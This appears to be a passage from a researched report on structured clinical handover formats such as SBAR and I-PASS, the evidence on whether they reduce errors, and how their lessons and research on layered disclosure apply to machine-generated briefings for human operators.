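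For the Assessment, the nurse says she hears no breath sounds on the right side of Mr Lakewood's chest and thinks he has a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. If she leaves this part out, the doctor has to make a diagnosis over the phone from the facts she selected. Many nurses recall being told in training that they "don't make diagnoses", which may explain why they need encouragement to offer one.

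Users of SBAR disagree about whether the Assessment should include opinions. The German guidance in *Structured patient handover in high-risk areas* reserves it for objective findings and puts personal judgements under Recommendation. Under that rule, the missing breath sounds belong in the Assessment and the suspected collapsed lung belongs under Recommendation. This separation lets a doctor accept the finding but reject the explanation. Because definitions differ, anyone who programs a machine to send SBAR messages has to choose one and make sure readers know which it is.

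In her Recommendation, the nurse asks the doctor to come immediately and says she thinks Mr Lakewood needs a chest tube. Without a request, the doctor has to work out why the nurse called. At St. Joseph, staff adapted quickly to the rest of SBAR but hesitated to make recommendations, so the medical director asked doctors to prompt them for one.

A nurse does not always have a diagnosis or a treatment to propose, and Leonard and colleagues warned against making doctors' help depend on a well-argued case. On Kaiser's maternity units, a nurse could say that something was wrong, she did not know what, and she needed the doctor now. The doctor always had to come. Not every call needs all four parts of SBAR. In Relias Media's *SBAR checklist can cut risk at patient handoff*, John Whittington, a safety officer at the company that ran St. Joseph, gave the example of a doctor who asks a nurse to phone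 with a particular laboratory result. When she calls an hour later, she can just give the result.

### Why a fixed format might help

Because the nurse and the doctor both know the order, the nurse has a reason to think about what is wrong and what should happen before she calls. The doctor knows that a request is coming and can listen to the history without interrupting to ask what the nurse wants.

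The format can also make omissions easier to notice. Relias Media's *Enhancing Patient Safety During Hand-Offs* argues that people notice a missing item more readily when they expect a regular pattern. If a nurse stops after the Background, the doctor can ask for the Assessment. But the format doesn't help the doctor notice a fact missing within a part. The SBAR message about Mr Lind had all four parts and still left out the sensor gap.

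Bonacum thought a social effect mattered more. A junior nurse who tells a doctor what to do may seem presumptuous, but if the hospital expects a recommendation on every call, she is following procedure. The doctor can still refuse. Bonacum thought this flattened the hierarchy for long enough to get the information across.

These explanations are plausible, but the people who proposed them drew on experience and did not test each one separately. A hospital that introduces SBAR usually also trains its staff, reminds them to speak up and tells doctors to listen. Any of these could improve calls even without the four headings.

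### Variants for other situations

Hospitals have changed the format to cover problems that the original handles poorly.

| Format | What it adds | Why this can matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISBAR | An introduction, in which the caller gives their identity | The receiver may not recognise the voice, and on a phone call may even go to the wrong ward |
| ABC-SBAR | The state of the patient's airway, breathing and circulation, before the Situation | In an emergency, a problem with any of these can kill within minutes |
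| I-PASS | A severity label, a list of tasks, plans for what might happen, and a summary by the receiver | The next team has to look after the patient for hours, not just answer one request |

I-PASS is better seen as a different format for a different job than as a variant of SBAR. As AHRQ describes it, the sender first classifies the patient as stable, unstable or a "watcher", who needs close observation. The sender then summarises the patient's case and lists the tasks to be done, with a deadline and a responsible person for each. The sender also explains what might go wrong and what to do about it. For example, a doctor might tell the night team to take blood samples if a patient's temperature rises above 38.5 °C. Finally, the receiver summarises what they heard, asks questions and repeats the main tasks. SBAR has no part for the receiver, although a doctor on the phone will usually ask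 questions.

### What happens in a spoken handover

From January 2006, the main US hospital accreditation body required hospitals to have a standard approach to handovers that included an opportunity to ask and answer questions. Hospitals could not comply just by giving staff a form with four headings.

Other dangerous workplaces rely heavily on conversation too. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) examined handovers at NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They listed 21 things people might do to make a handover safer, then looked for each in records of more than 400 hours of observation. Every handover they observed was a face-to-face conversation lasting one to 15 minutes.

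Patterson and colleagues found 19 of the 21 practices in at least one workplace. The two they never saw were repeating information back to check it and giving updates in the same order every time. Both absences are surprising, since I-PASS includes the first practice and SBAR is built on the second. However, the observers had collected most of their data for other purposes and could have missed some practices. The results suggest that experienced people who can question each other manage without a fixed order, but they do not show that a fixed order is useless, because the study did not measure which practices prevented errors.

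At mission control, incoming staff asked 75 questions during 16 shift changes. Eight, such as "Do you know that for sure?", were meant to catch mistakes. They used the rest to raise new topics, ask for details or check that the listener had understood. Someone just arriving can spot an assumption that the outgoing person has stopped questioning.

Incoming staff also looked at the system for themselves. At the nuclear plants, they walked along the control panels and checked the displays and alarms. Ambulance dispatchers had a map showing where each vehicle was, so they did not read out locations. They mentioned what was wrong or missing on the map, such as a faulty position signal or a broken stretcher.

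People also showed clearly when responsibility passed to the next person. At the railway centre, the incoming dispatcher took the outgoing dispatcher's seat and began answering the audio system. One ambulance dispatcher said that plugging in your headphones too early was "almost insulting", because it signalled that you were taking over. Staff sometimes delayed the transfer until they had finished an important task. In one exceptional case, mission control staff delayed it for several hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault in one of the shuttle's power units.

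### What changes when a machine is the sender

Software can follow the order of SBAR more reliably than a tired nurse, but missing information may become harder to notice. A language model told to fill four headings will usually write something under each, while a nurse who does not know what is wrong tends to hesitate or say so. To keep such gaps visible, a designer could let the program write "cause unknown" and list the data it lacks.

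Permission to speak up matters much less for a program, since fear of the doctor and worry about one's career only hold back people. The risk may even be the opposite one, that operators follow the program's recommendations too readily.

The handover conversation is harder to replace. Patterson and colleagues judged in 2004 that automatic logs could supplement a human handover but not replace it, because the logs could not highlight significant changes, unexpected events or urgent priorities. A current language model can attempt all three, which weakens that objection. It can also answer questions such as "Do you know that for sure?", but its answers help the operator only if it checks them against the original record rather than just rereading its own summary.

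Sending a message does not transfer responsibility. A nurse may glance at an alert on a phone while someone else assumes she is dealing with it. The software could ask her to confirm she is taking the case, show her name to the rest of the team, and contact another person if nobody responds. A program should also finish or undo any half-completed step before it hands over, or report exactly where it stopped. Otherwise, an employee who takes over from a customer-service program might issue a refund the program has already sent.

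### Google's briefing for customer service

Google published a design for this kind of handover in *Generative AI Synthesis of Automated Interactions into a Structured Agent Briefing*. According to the paper, a chatbot that cannot settle a case often passes an employee an unsorted transcript. In the proposed system, separate software reads the transcript, customer information and the chatbot's internal state, then writes a briefing that could include a summary, a diagnosis of the failure or a recommended next step.

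Suppose a customer says that a parcel never arrived, but the chatbot cannot find the order. An invented briefing might compare with SBAR as follows:

| SBAR part | Nearest part of the briefing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situation | Summary | The customer wants a refund for a missing parcel |
| Background | Also the summary | The courier marked the parcel as delivered on Tuesday |
| Assessment | Failure diagnosis | The chatbot searched the wrong customer account |
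| Recommendation | Recommended next action | A button that issues the refund |

The Assessment differs most, because a nurse assesses the patient, while the failure diagnosis mainly covers what went wrong in the automated conversation. In this example, it explains why the chatbot could not find the order but not what happened to the parcel. Knowing about the wrong account keeps the employee from repeating the search, but the employee also needs the parcel's history to tell whether a refund is due.

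The recommendation also works differently, because it is an interactive element. Dr Preston would still have to examine Mr Lakewood before inserting a chest tube, while an employee might be able to issue a refund with one click. One click saves time when the suggestion is right, but it removes some of the effort that might have led the employee to check it.

In Google's abstract, a briefing "could include" the three elements, so an employee would not necessarily expect all of them or notice when one was missing. The abstract does not mention a way to question the software or to accept responsibility for the case. The briefing is a design proposal, and the claim that it may make handovers more efficient comes without reported results from users.

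## Does SBAR reduce errors?

Hospitals have used SBAR for more than twenty years. Many have counted errors or injuries before and after introducing it, and the counts usually fell. But few of these studies can show that SBAR caused the drop, and researchers have rarely checked whether the receiver understood the patient better.

### Eleven studies and 26 outcomes

Müller, Jürgens and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety*, searched five databases for studies of SBAR's effects on patients, and later reviews still rely on their findings. They included a study if staff used SBAR in routine care, SBAR was its main subject, and it reported at least one patient outcome, such as deaths or falls. These criteria excluded surveys of staff opinion and large safety programmes in which SBAR was only one component, and 11 of the 701 articles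 met them.

Eight of the 11 studies compared results before and after SBAR was introduced. The other three had a separate comparison group, but only one of them assigned the groups at random. Together the studies measured 26 outcomes.

| Result after SBAR | Number of outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 8 |
| Described as better, with no statistical test | 11 |
| No significant change | 6 |
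| Described as worse, with no statistical test | 1 |

The 19 improvements out of 26 are less convincing than they look, because all 11 of the untested ones came from four before-and-after studies. In one of these studies, a hospital reported that deaths fell by 11%, adverse events by 65% and bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, by 83%. A new order for handovers is unlikely to have prevented most of the infections. The hospital was probably also changing other things, which could have reduced the adverse events too.

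Some outcomes are also hard to classify as better or worse. In a Belgian-led study of phone calls about deteriorating patients, unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions, while admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8 per 1,000. Müller and colleagues list both changes as improvements, presumably because nurses got patients to intensive care sooner. That is reasonable, but someone could also have called a drop in intensive care admissions an improvement. The only outcome that got worse was the number of falls at a rehabilitation clinic, though serious falls there became rarer. Staff may have started to report minor falls that they used to ignore.

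The randomised trial took place in nursing homes and tested SBAR in nurses' phone calls to doctors about warfarin, the blood thinner involved in the dosing error at St. Joseph. Patients in the homes that used SBAR spent 4.5% more time in the target range for clotting than patients in the other homes. The trial's main outcome was preventable harm from warfarin, for which the odds ratio was 0.9 (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.4). That result is consistent with a halving of the odds of harm, no effect, or a 40% increase.

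Two more nursing-home studies looked at whether better calls kept residents out of hospital. The six-month study found significantly fewer avoidable hospital stays, but the 20-month study found no significant change. Staff may have used SBAR less over time, but neither study reported how often they used it.

On a standard scale for study quality, Müller and colleagues rated the randomised trial strong, one other controlled study moderate and the remaining nine weak. In their abstract they report "moderate evidence" that SBAR improves safety, but in their discussion they call the quality of the evidence low, which fits their ratings better. They also point out that none of the 11 studies measured the communication itself, so even where patients did better, nobody knows whether clearer messages to doctors were the reason.

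### What an effect size of 74% means

*The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover* (Lazzari and Rabottini, 2025), a more recent review, reached a much more confident conclusion. It combined 29 studies of SBAR and ISBAR (SBAR with an introduction first), reported an overall effect of 74.24%, and concluded that ISBAR had improved the quality of care.

The figure doesn't mean that ISBAR prevented 74% of errors or helped 74% of nurses. It is a "common language effect size", the probability that a randomly chosen score from the ISBAR group is higher than a randomly chosen score from the comparison group. If ISBAR made no difference, the probability would be 50%. For two groups whose scores follow bell curves of equal width, the formula is

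probability = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where d is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion of the normal curve. A probability of 74.24% corresponds to a d of about 0.92, which is large by the usual conventions. How impressive that is depends on what the scores measured.

| What the studies measured | Results | Effect size | Certainty, as rated in the review |
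| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication and handover skills | 13 | 76% | Moderate |
| Confidence and preparedness | 8 | 74% | Moderate |
| Communication between professions | 6 | 76% | Moderate |
| Whether nurses send more messages than they receive | 1 | 74% | Very low |
| Patient safety | 2 | 65% | Very low |

(The rows add up to 30, although the review gives the total as 29.)

Only two of the results concern patient safety, and their effect is the smallest in the table. Most of the others show that people communicated better or felt more confident, and the review accepted studies of students and training exercises. Someone who has just practised ISBAR will probably do well on a test of handover skills, especially if the examiner marks against the same headings. The average also includes a finding that nurses send more messages than they receive, which isn't an effect of ISBAR.

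The results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences between the studies, was about 95%. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular hospital should expect.

Lazzari and Rabottini acknowledge that almost all the studies were cross-sectional (they observed people at one point in time) and that such studies can show associations but not causes. Their causal conclusion, that ISBAR improved care, therefore doesn't follow from this evidence. The review does make it plausible that ISBAR training teaches people to give a tidier handover and makes them feel more prepared to do so.

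### Why another review rates the evidence as low

*Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from 2013 to mid-2024 on 12 handover formats. It includes only studies of handovers within one hospital unit, mostly at shift changes, that reported effects on patients' safety. Only SBAR and I-PASS, a longer format with a task list and a summary by the receiver, had evidence from more than one study or setting. The reviewers rated the evidence that SBAR improves safety as low certainty and the evidence for I-PASS as moderate.

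These terms come from a grading system called GRADE. Low certainty means the true effect could differ substantially from what the studies suggest, so SBAR may still work well. The rating for SBAR is based largely on the 11 studies from the 2018 review, which McCarthy and colleagues accepted without reassessing them.

*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, the same team's official report for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, says that I-PASS "probably improves" patient outcomes and that SBAR "may improve" them. The journal article's abstract uses "probably" for both. "May" is the better word for SBAR, since GRADE normally reserves "probably" for evidence of moderate certainty.

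### When the order improves but the content does not

A Norwegian study shows that a handover format can change the order of a message without adding to it. In *Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication*, Reime, Tangvik and colleagues (2024) observed 25 handovers from intensive care nurses to general ward nurses before ISBAR training and 25 afterwards. The training was a 30-minute session with two short videos, and the hospital put up posters and gave out pocket cards and mouse mats as reminders.

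Before the training, 15 of the 25 handovers had no clear structure, compared with eight afterwards. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and one more unstructured handover after the training would have raised p to about 0.09. The observers also checked whether each nurse mentioned 26 items that a ward needs to know. After the training, nurses mentioned 12 items more often, nine less often and five equally often, but none of the changes was significant. The number of nurses who gave the patient's name rose from 20 to 24. The number who said whether the patient had an infection or needed isolation fell from ten to four, although the patients in the second group may have had fewer infections.

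Reime and colleagues thought their study was probably too small to detect moderate changes in content. Nurses already mentioned many of the items in more than 80% of handovers at the start, which left little room for improvement, and the hospital was in the middle of a major relocation. The study therefore can't show that ISBAR leaves content unchanged, but it does show why tidiness is poor evidence that a message is complete.

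In a review of SBAR training by Lo and colleagues, summarised by Reime's team, three of four classroom studies found that trainees followed the format much more closely after training, but all five studies in working hospitals found only small or moderate improvements. A nurse who can give a perfect SBAR message in a classroom may not do so on a ward when tired or interrupted.

### A better form, or the same form with software?

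*Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much more striking results from a Chinese children's department. The study compared two three-month periods on the same three wards, with the same 47 nurses. From January to March 2024, the nurses wrote SBAR notes by hand. From June to August, software filled in much of each note from hospital records, and the nurses corrected and completed it. The new form also included an early warning score, which combines signs that a child may be getting worse.

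| Outcome | Handwritten SBAR | Electronic SBAR with warning score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handovers with an error or omission | 69 of 384 (18.0%) | 27 of 395 (6.8%) |
| Time to write the report | 4.5 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Time for the bedside handover | 6.0 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| Children with an adverse event | 23 of 206 (11.2%) | 10 of 212 (4.7%) |
| Children moved unexpectedly to intensive care | 8 of 206 (3.9%) | 2 of 212 (0.9%) |

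All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. However, the nurses used SBAR in both periods, so the study compares two ways of producing an SBAR message and does not test whether SBAR is better than no SBAR.

Even on that question, the researchers could not separate the effects of the software, the warning score, the new workflow and two months of training. They also noted that illnesses and workloads on a children's ward differ between winter and summer. Some of the measurements may also have favoured the new form. The team based its checklist of errors on the new template, including the warning score, so nurses in the first period may have lost marks for omitting items that were not on their old form. Nurses timed their own report-writing in the first period, but the software timed it in the second.

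The study is still useful to anyone designing machine-generated messages. Automatic extraction should reduce copying errors and forgotten items, and the fall from 18% to 7% is large enough that season and measurement probably don't explain all of it. If so, at least some of the improvement came from changing how the facts got into the four parts, since the hospital already used the headings.

### Does the receiver understand more?

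Researchers usually score a handover by having an observer tick off which items on a checklist the sender mentioned. A nurse can hear all 26 items on a checklist and still not realise which patient needs her first. To test whether she understood, researchers would have to ask her afterwards, for example, what is wrong with the patient, what might happen overnight and what she should do first.

*Effect of mind mapping combined with the SBAR shift turnover model* (Che, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this than most studies. It examined handovers of 96 patients with new cardiac stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open. Seven nurses used the ward's traditional method. Another seven drew a mind map for each patient, with branches for topics such as pain, bleeding and fluids, and then gave an SBAR handover from it.

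The researchers also scored how well nurses knew their patients' condition. The mind-map group averaged 7.95 out of 10 and the traditional group 6.87, a significant difference. Handovers took 1.9 minutes in the mind-map group and 3.0 in the traditional group. But drawing a diagram of a patient is a good way to learn about that patient, so the higher score may have little to do with SBAR or even with hearing a handover.

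One of the seven nurses in the mind-map group had a defective handover, compared with five of the seven in the traditional group. The figures for adverse events were also one and five. With only 14 nurses, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.103).

Small numbers are common in this research. *The design and application of an intensive care unit point-of-care nursing handover* reports that an SBAR checklist reduced the rate of nursing-risk events from 5% to 1.67%, or from three events in 60 handovers to one in 60. If the checklist had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about six times in ten.

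Simulations make it easier to question the receiver, because the experimenter knows the right answers, but they can measure the sender instead. According to *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation*, Lazzara and colleagues compared SBAR with Flex 11 in a simulation. Flex 11 is a set of cards covering 11 categories of information. People who used the cards conveyed more information in the same time and had more positive attitudes. More categories naturally prompt more facts, but the listener may not be able to use them. As with a raw data dump, adding facts can make a message harder to understand.

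### The evidence for I-PASS

The best-known evidence that structured handovers prevent errors is the main study of I-PASS, which Starmer and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. It covered nine training programmes for children's doctors, with 5,516 admissions before they adopted I-PASS and 5,224 after. McCarthy and colleagues report that medical errors fell by nearly a quarter, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events (harm that better care could have avoided) fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100.

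Three hospitals had no significant reduction in errors, and one recorded more errors than before. Rates of falls, infections caught in hospital and errors in procedures stayed about the same. This is weak evidence that the handover change caused the overall drop in errors, because a general improvement in care might have reduced those rates too. Medication errors did not fall either, which is more surprising, since doctors routinely discuss drugs at handover.

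The hospitals introduced the five I-PASS headings as part of a larger program. Doctors attended a two-hour workshop on teamwork and the format, followed by an hour of role play, and could study a computer module on their own. Senior doctors learned to watch handovers and give feedback, and a campaign promoted the change throughout each hospital. Written handover notes also became much more complete. The study is good evidence for this combination of training, written notes and supervision, but it can't show how much the I-PASS headings themselves contributed.

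An earlier study by the same team suggests that the choice of acronym may not matter much. On two children's wards, the researchers introduced a different one, SIGNOUT?, along with training, a quiet room for handovers and a joint handover for the whole team. Errors fell by 46%, from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. That is a larger improvement than in the later study, which made similar changes alongside its own acronym. But these wards had more errors to begin with, so the results don't allow a direct comparison of the two formats.

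Later studies of I-PASS have been less encouraging. Two randomised trials found no significant effect on patients, though McCarthy and colleagues point out that the trials measured outcomes such as length of stay, which are less sensitive to a bad handover than medical errors are. They also note that most of the favourable evidence comes from the people who developed I-PASS. Their rating was initially low because the study designs were weak. They raised it to moderate partly because they found the theory behind structured handovers persuasive and similar methods have worked in aviation. Readers who find the theory less persuasive could reasonably leave the rating at low.

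### Why the format's own effect is hard to isolate

A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of SBAR from the effects of other changes. Suppose a ward introduces SBAR in April and has fewer errors in summer than in winter. The training and the encouragement to speak up that came with it may have helped as much as the four headings. Staff may also have taken more care because someone was counting mistakes, and there may have been fewer patients with flu.

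Most of the research has this weakness. *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols*, by Keebler and colleagues (2016), combined 36 studies of handover formats in working hospitals, all of them before-and-after studies. A trade article about such research, *patient handoff protocols* (2016), reports that studies that found no effect seemed to be going unpublished. If so, even a careful average of the published results would overstate the benefit.

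Researchers can separate the effect of SBAR from other changes over time by introducing it on different wards at different times, in random order, and comparing the wards that use it with those still waiting. This doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training that comes with it. To do that, researchers need to give the comparison group training and a different handover form, much as a drug trial may give some patients a placebo.

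A German trial in seven intensive care wards did something close to this. Doctors used a tablet with a checklist called ISBAR3, which adds risks and a read-back by the receiver to the usual parts. In the control periods, they used the same tablet with a different checklist, which covered items such as vaccinations and insurance. In both periods, doctors therefore had a new device, brief instructions and the feeling of taking part in a study. Across 1,038 admissions and 61 doctors, McCarthy and colleagues report no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or returns to intensive care.

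This is the fairest test of the format among these studies. It found no benefit, but a trial of that size could easily miss a real one. There are many steps between a phone call and a death, and other people and events influence the result at each one. In a hypothetical hospital, 5 in 100 admissions lead to an adverse event, a muddled message is decisive in a tenth of those events, and SBAR prevents a third of that tenth. The rate would fall from 5 to about 4.83 per 100, and researchers would need more than 250,000 admissions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

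The same reasoning makes very large effects suspicious. One hospital's figures seemed to suggest that SBAR reduced adverse events by 65%. For SBAR alone to do that, bad communication would have to be decisive in at least 65% of adverse events, and SBAR would have to prevent nearly all of those. The main US accreditation body found that poor communication contributed to more than 60% of the adverse events it reviewed, but a contributing factor is often one of several, and fixing it may not prevent the harm.

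Researchers would do better to measure more direct effects of the message, such as whether the doctor understood the problem or chose the right treatment. Müller and colleagues list many studies outside their review in which communication seemed to improve after SBAR. But studies tend to measure either communication or patient outcomes, not both. In the review by Lo and colleagues, none of the ten studies that reported patient outcomes also measured whether messages were clear or whether staff followed the format. When such a study finds no benefit, SBAR may have failed, or staff may not have used it.

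The effect of SBAR's format would be easier to test with messages from software, because a program can give two groups of operators the same facts, under SBAR headings for one group and in a different order for the other. The result would not apply to nurses on the phone, because SBAR also changes their training and confidence.

### Does a cheap format need less proof?

SBAR spread long before anyone had tested it properly. In 2009, *Systematic review of handoff mnemonics literature* found 46 articles describing 24 handover formats, most often SBAR. Only four of the articles were research studies of these formats, with between 10 and 100 participants each.

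SBAR's defenders can reply that it doesn't need the kind of proof a new drug does. A nurse can learn the four parts in half an hour and carry them on a card. Several studies found that handovers became shorter, and none of the 11 in the 2018 review found a significant increase in harm. There are also plausible reasons to expect a fixed order to help. McCarthy and colleagues rate the evidence for SBAR as low but still advise hospitals that want to improve safety to consider SBAR or I-PASS.

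A good argument for trying SBAR is that staff have to present handover information in some order, and there is no evidence that leaving the order to chance is safer. The argument for a cheap version is weaker, because the largest study with a clear fall in errors tested an expensive programme. The nine hospitals that used I-PASS paid for workshops, observation and feedback, so their results don't show that pocket cards alone would work as well. Even the modest Norwegian programme took 75 hours of nurses' time, at half an hour for each of 150 nurses, and produced no measurable gain in handover content.

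Müller and colleagues also warn that managers who believe SBAR has solved the problem of communication may stop looking for better solutions. A hospital can avoid this by testing SBAR as it introduces it. It could randomly choose which wards start first, and occasionally ask the person who took a call what the problem was and what they planned to do about it.

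## How does progressive disclosure work, and do people open the layers?

The receiver of an SBAR message has to ask for anything the sender left out. With progressive disclosure, readers can find it themselves, because the full record sits below a short first layer. But they still have to decide to look, and they have little reason to if the first layer seems complete.

### From hidden features to hidden facts

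The pattern comes from software for beginners. In 1984, John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM published a study of a word processor with "training wheels". As Nielsen describes it, they blocked the program's advanced functions, so new users who chose one only saw a message that it was unavailable. Beginners with this version learned to type a basic letter faster and scored better on a comprehension test afterwards. Those with the full version spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the reduced version prevented.

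The beginners could not open the blocked functions, so the study shows that a reduced screen helps people learn, but not whether they find the functions it hides. The study was also about features, as was Nielsen's early advice. Brajeshwar's *Progressive Disclosure by Jakob Nielsen (Usability Expert)*, a 2006 blog post, quotes his recommendation to move advanced or rarely used features to a second screen. Someone who can't find a feature usually knows what they want to do and can search for it, but an operator who is missing a fact may not know that there is anything to search for.

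Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, applied a similar idea to large collections of data. *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996) gave designers the rule "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The user starts with a view of the entire collection, zooms in on an interesting part and filters out the rest. When a few dozen items remain, the user can click on one to see its details. The paper repeats the rule once for each project in which Shneiderman had rediscovered it, so the rule is a lesson from design practice rather than an experimental result.

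Shneiderman's overview shows every item in compressed form, while Nielsen's first layer shows only a few selected items. Users of an overview may therefore spot a gap or an outlier before they open anything. If the ward monitor opened with a timeline of Mr Lind's whole night, the nurse could see a mark for the lost sensor signal beside the sudden drop in pressure. The two lines of text in the layered example don't show that the signal was lost.

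### What makes a reader go deeper?

A fact in a lower layer helps only if the operator suspects that something useful is there, opens the layer, finds the fact and recognises what it means. The suspicion has to come from the first layer or from the operator's own knowledge. The format is fragile because the fact that would make an operator suspicious may itself be in the lower layer.

A good label on the control can help. Nielsen recommends "Advanced color settings" over "More…", because people scanning a screen often judge a link by its first word or two. On the ward, "Sensor lost signal at 02:37" would be a better label than "Details". It also puts the most important part of the fact on the first layer, so the nurse can read it without opening the next one.

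Opening each deeper level takes a click and some time, and readers may lose their place on the screen. Nielsen advises designers to stop at two levels. He estimates that each extra level halves the chance that people discover what is there, but says he has not measured this. If he is right, and 40% of readers would find a fact on the second level, only 20% would find it on the third and 10% on the fourth.

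The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a short first layer is quicker to use. Nielsen bases this partly on Hick's law, which says that the time to choose among n equally likely options grows with log₂(n + 1). Cutting 30 options to three reduces that term from about 5 to 2, or by about 60%. The law covers choosing from a menu, but a nurse reading an alarm has to work out what the readings mean together, and removing some of them can make that harder.

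Nielsen suggests choosing what goes on the first layer by how often people use it, so that they can complete about 80% of their tasks without opening anything. He also says that information critical to a decision, such as a price or a risk, must always be on the first layer. These two rules can conflict for an operator. For example, the gap in Mr Lind's sensor signal would go on a lower layer if sorted by frequency of use, but on the first layer if treated as critical. Nielsen gives critical information priority, but to apply that rule a designer must know in advance which facts will be critical. Woods and colleagues raised the same problem with filters.

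Nielsen recommends that AI answers give the verdict first and put caveats and the degree of uncertainty one tap deeper. That is sensible for someone casually asking whether a website needs a redesign. But when an operator is about to act on a diagnosis, the uncertainty is often critical to the decision, so by Nielsen's own rule it belongs at the top.

### Why more detail did not win people over

The most detailed research on layered explanations began with the E-meter, a web program that Springer and Whittaker (2018) built and described in *Progressive Disclosure: Designing for Effective Transparency*. Users wrote about an emotional experience while a gauge showed how positive or negative the program rated their text. The program had weights for the 600 words that best predicted mood, and it updated its rating whenever the user typed one of them.

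One version showed only the gauge. The other also coloured individual words, green for positive and orange or red for negative, so users could see what was moving the gauge. Both versions used the same model and gave the same ratings.

The researchers recruited 100 people online and excluded 26 because of their answers to open questions. The remaining 74 first watched animations of both versions, with dummy Latin text, and predicted how accurate each would be. Their predictions averaged 4.57 for the version with coloured words and 4.24 for the plain gauge, a small but statistically significant difference. They then wrote at least 100 words with each version, half starting with one and half with the other. For future use, 37 chose the coloured words and 37 the plain gauge. Participants also trusted the two about equally.

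Springer and Whittaker had expected more participants to choose the detailed version, because people's accuracy ratings strongly predicted their final choice. Participants had initially leaned slightly towards detail, though they expressed this as a prediction about accuracy rather than a preference. They lost that leaning but did not turn against detail.

Thirteen participants preferred the plain gauge because they found the coloured words distracting, but scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire were almost identical for the two versions. The words may have annoyed participants without adding much to their work, or the questionnaire may have been too coarse to detect the difference.

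Another reason was that almost a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge wrongly thought the program took the whole context of their writing into account. Both versions only added up individual words. Because the plain gauge gave them less information, they had assumed the program was more sophisticated than it was.

The coloured words also let users see the program's mistakes. One participant had used the word "isolated" to express their most negative thought, saw that the program had marked it as unimportant and "couldn't get past that". Users of the plain gauge could not see such mistakes, so the mistakes gave them no reason to think less of the program.

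Interviews with 12 students showed that detail could look wrong even when the program was working as intended. The program gave the word "I" a slightly negative weight, which agrees with research linking frequent use of "I" to low mood, but several students thought this was a mistake. Others expected the gauge to reflect the ratio of green words to red ones and were confused when it didn't. One strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones, which one student worked out after thinking about it for longer.

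Springer and Whittaker concluded that users may benefit from "initially simplified feedback that hides potential system errors" and helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. They proposed an E-meter that at first shows only the gauge. Pressing a button would show a one-sentence explanation, pressing it again would show the most influential words, and further presses would show the remaining words and information about the data and the model. The idea came partly from a student who had opened the coloured words, pointed at the button again and was disappointed to learn that there was nothing more.

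Springer and Whittaker did not test this design, although later summaries can give the impression that someone has. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, reports an earlier finding that users can benefit from progressive disclosure, in words very close to Springer and Whittaker's abstract. Their evidence came from comparing two amounts of detail and interviewing a dozen students, so it supports the proposal only indirectly. The survey also describes an experiment with 199 people in which interactive displays improved understanding of an admissions algorithm compared with static ones. That is encouraging, but an interactive display may let people do much more than open layers.

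### The danger of hiding errors from an operator

There is a reasonable argument for hiding small errors. The program could misjudge a word and still rate the whole text about right, so a user who rejects the rating over that word is worse off. An operator who sees every doubtful intermediate step might likewise reject a sound recommendation, which is under-reliance.

Some of the doubts about the E-meter were justified. The model accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's moods, and its ratings were off by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale. Users who saw the mistakes and lost confidence may therefore have judged the program more accurately than those who saw only the gauge.

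*Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, Springer's (2019) doctoral dissertation, reports another experiment on how people judge a program when they have only its verdict to go on. Springer randomly assigned 41 people to one of two versions of the E-meter. He measured how far each person's own view of their text differed from what they thought the gauge showed, then compared this gap with how accurate they considered the program.

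With the plain gauge, people called the program accurate if it agreed with them and inaccurate if it didn't. The correlation between the size of the disagreement and perceived accuracy was −0.90. With the coloured words, it was only −0.18 and not statistically significant. When the gauge agreed with people, seeing the detail lowered their opinion of the program, because they noticed odd judgements about single words. When it disagreed with them, the detail raised their opinion, because they could at least see what the program was meant to do. In Springer's model, the effect of the detail switched from negative to positive at a gap of roughly one and a half points, on a scale where "strongly negative" is 1 and "slightly negative" is 3.

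People can sensibly judge the E-meter against their own feelings, which they know, but operators often don't know the true situation and may already believe something false. The crew at Three Mile Island thought the reactor had too much cooling water. A first layer showing a high water level would have matched that belief, and they would have had no reason to open a second layer showing the falling pressure. The main danger of hiding errors and contrary evidence is that operators are least likely to look further when the summary confirms their mistake.

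In the interviews that Springer reports, apparently with the same 12 students, only half of those who began with the plain gauge alone understood how the program worked. One student wondered whether it was responding to tone of voice. Another called it inaccurate, then saw the coloured words and realised that it had scored "best friend" as positive in a sentence about a best friend's arrest. This kind of detail would help an operator, because it shows why the output is wrong and when it might be wrong again.

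Springer and Whittaker acknowledge that errors had very minor consequences for their participants and call for research with higher stakes. Until someone does that research, their advice to start simple is better suited to teaching people how a system works than to deciding what an operator sees before approving an action.

### Two accounts of one experiment

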